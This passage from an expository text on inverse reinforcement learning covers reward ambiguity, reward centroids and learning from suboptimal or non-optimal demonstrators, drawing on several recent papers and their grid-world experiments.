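Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that compatibility cannot identify the true reward any better than the feasible set can. In one of their examples, an expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and always chooses the muffin. One reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another swaps the values of the cake and the soup. Both have a non-compatibility of 0.01, because the choice of the muffin doesn't show how the expert would rank the other two.

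The same problem can make the inferred specification unsafe. Suppose the robot has ten moves and the nearest lava is eleven moves away. No possible trace touches lava, so "recharge" and "avoid lava and recharge" accept exactly the same traces. They predict the same behaviour and have the same likelihood, however many demonstrations there are. A prior that favours short descriptions will choose "recharge". If someone then moves the robot to a map with lava in front of the charger, a planner that uses this specification may drive through it.

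If the robot could reach the lava but has no reason to go near it, the demonstrations may contain a little information. Suppose two tasks lead to the same behaviour except at one fork, where the robot goes left 50 percent of the time under the first and 51 percent under the second. If the first is the true task, reaching odds of 100 to 1 in its favour takes about 23,000 demonstrations on average. When two tasks lead to exactly the same behaviour, as many of the best automata in the DISS experiments do, demonstrations never change the odds.

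Observations of a different kind can help when more of the same kind would not. Lazzati and colleagues mention demonstrations in several environments or by several experts, and other kinds of human feedback. On the grid, one detour around lava that blocks the shortest route would be better evidence than the five million demonstrations.

### Choosing one reward from the set

A planner needs a single reward, so the learner has to choose among the feasible ones, those that fit the demonstrations. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider a learner that must act in a new environment and knows only the demonstrations and how the expert's policy relates to its reward. They choose the policy with the smallest average loss over a bounded set of feasible rewards. Minimising the worst loss over that set is more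 cautious, but it can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. Many other methods use whichever feasible reward their algorithm finds, which can work badly if the true reward is different.

This requires solving only one planning problem. A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so its average total across the set of reward functions equals its total under their average. The learner can therefore plan for that average, called the centroid.

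The centroid depends on how the learner weights the rewards. If all rewards between −1 and 1 get equal weight, some policies are optimal for a larger share of them than others. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values and penalties that a reward implies, and prove that every deterministic policy then gets an equal share. For noisy experts, they prove the same for policies that give every action at least a minimum probability. The resulting centroids have simple formulas, shown here after rescaling.

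| Assumption about the expert | Reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 1 if the expert takes a in s, 0 if it takes another action there, 1/A if it never visits s |
| Maximum causal entropy | ln π(a given s) |
| Action probabilities based on optimal action values, as in Bayesian IRL | ln π(a given s) minus the logarithm of the most likely action's probability in s |

The two logarithmic formulas require an expert that can reach every state. If the optimal expert never visited a lava tile or a plain tile, both get a reward of 1/4 with four moves, so averaging over the possibilities doesn't reveal which one is dangerous.

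The formulas differ greatly in how much data they need. Suppose the expert reaches each of 64 tiles in at least a tenth of its demonstrations, and each demonstration has at least 64 steps. If the expert is deterministic and optimal, 72 demonstrations are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95 percent probability. The maximum causal entropy formula depends on how often the expert takes each action, not just whether it does. Its guarantee requires about 32 million demonstrations for an error of 0.1, even if every action has a probability of at least 5 percent.

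In simulations, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the agent right. Planning with the centroid then produced behaviour much like that of a policy designed to match how often the expert took each action in each tile. If the assumption about the expert is correct, planning with the centroid in the original environment provably gives behaviour that is optimal under the true reward. In a new environment, it seems closer to imitating the expert's actions than to pursuing the expert's goal.

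### Imperfect demonstrators

The basic feasible set assumes that the expert never makes a mistake. The penalty is 0 for every action the expert takes, so if the expert carelessly steps into water once, the inferred reward must make that step no worse than the usual one. Maximum entropy models allow occasional mistakes, but they assume that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. A demonstrator who makes the same serious mistake every time violates this assumption, and the learner will treat the mistake as intentional.

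Knowing how good the demonstrators are can help. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) add less skilled demonstrators to an optimal one, as when a racing team has recordings of both professionals and trainees. For each less skilled demonstrator, the learner is given an upper limit ξ on how much worse that demonstrator performs than the optimal one.

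In the simplest example from Poiani and colleagues, the optimal expert takes one action and the other demonstrator takes another. The optimal expert's action must have at least as high a reward, and the limit on the other demonstrator's suboptimality means that the difference cannot exceed ξ. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal expert alone rules out half of the possible pairs of rewards. With ξ = 0.1, only 9.5 percent of the pairs remain. The extra demonstrator is useful only if it behaves differently from the optimal one and performs almost as well. A limit so loose that any behaviour would satisfy it rules out no further rewards. Poiani and colleagues also show that estimating the smaller set takes more data than the basic problem.

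A lower limit on the demonstrator's loss can show that lava is dangerous, but an upper limit cannot, because it only restricts how bad the demonstrator's actions can be. If a robot follows the optimal route except that it crosses lava, and the learner knows that this robot did worse by at least 0.5, then every reward that fits must penalise the crossing. Lazzati and colleagues include lower limits in their 2025 version of compatibility, which measures how far the demonstrator's loss under a given reward lies outside a known range.

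Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not assume an optimal expert. Each demonstrator is given an upper limit on its loss. These limits impose linear constraints on the rewards, and the learner keeps the rewards that satisfy all of them. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set.

Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards are nearly correct if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the limits are tight. These rewards can also be nearly correct when no demonstrator is close to optimal. This requires that, for every reward that would make the truly optimal behaviour look bad, some demonstrator's limit rules it out.

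Two experiments tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent to another tile. In the first, each new demonstrator knew how to use one more portal than the last. In the second, each demonstrator knew how to use a single, different portal. The table shows how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible under the inferred reward, so lower values are better.

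| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knows a single portal, 19 out of 20 ignore any given portal. Maximum entropy fits the combined data, where ignoring portals is the normal behaviour, so adding demonstrators hardly helps. In a second test, a small language model learned to score sequences of calls to arithmetic tools from five demonstrators who each knew one tool. With all five, the feasible-set method preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. Maximum entropy averaged 32 percent, which is worse than guessing.

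Some ambiguity remains even with many demonstrators, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes all of them optimal and so can't be ruled out. Kim and colleagues avoid this reward by choosing the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be poor, such as random behaviour.

When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. Loose limits leave more rewards in the set, but limits that are too tight do more harm. If we assume a demonstrator is within 0.05 of optimal when its true loss is 0.2, the constraint excludes the true reward, and later demonstrations cannot restore it.
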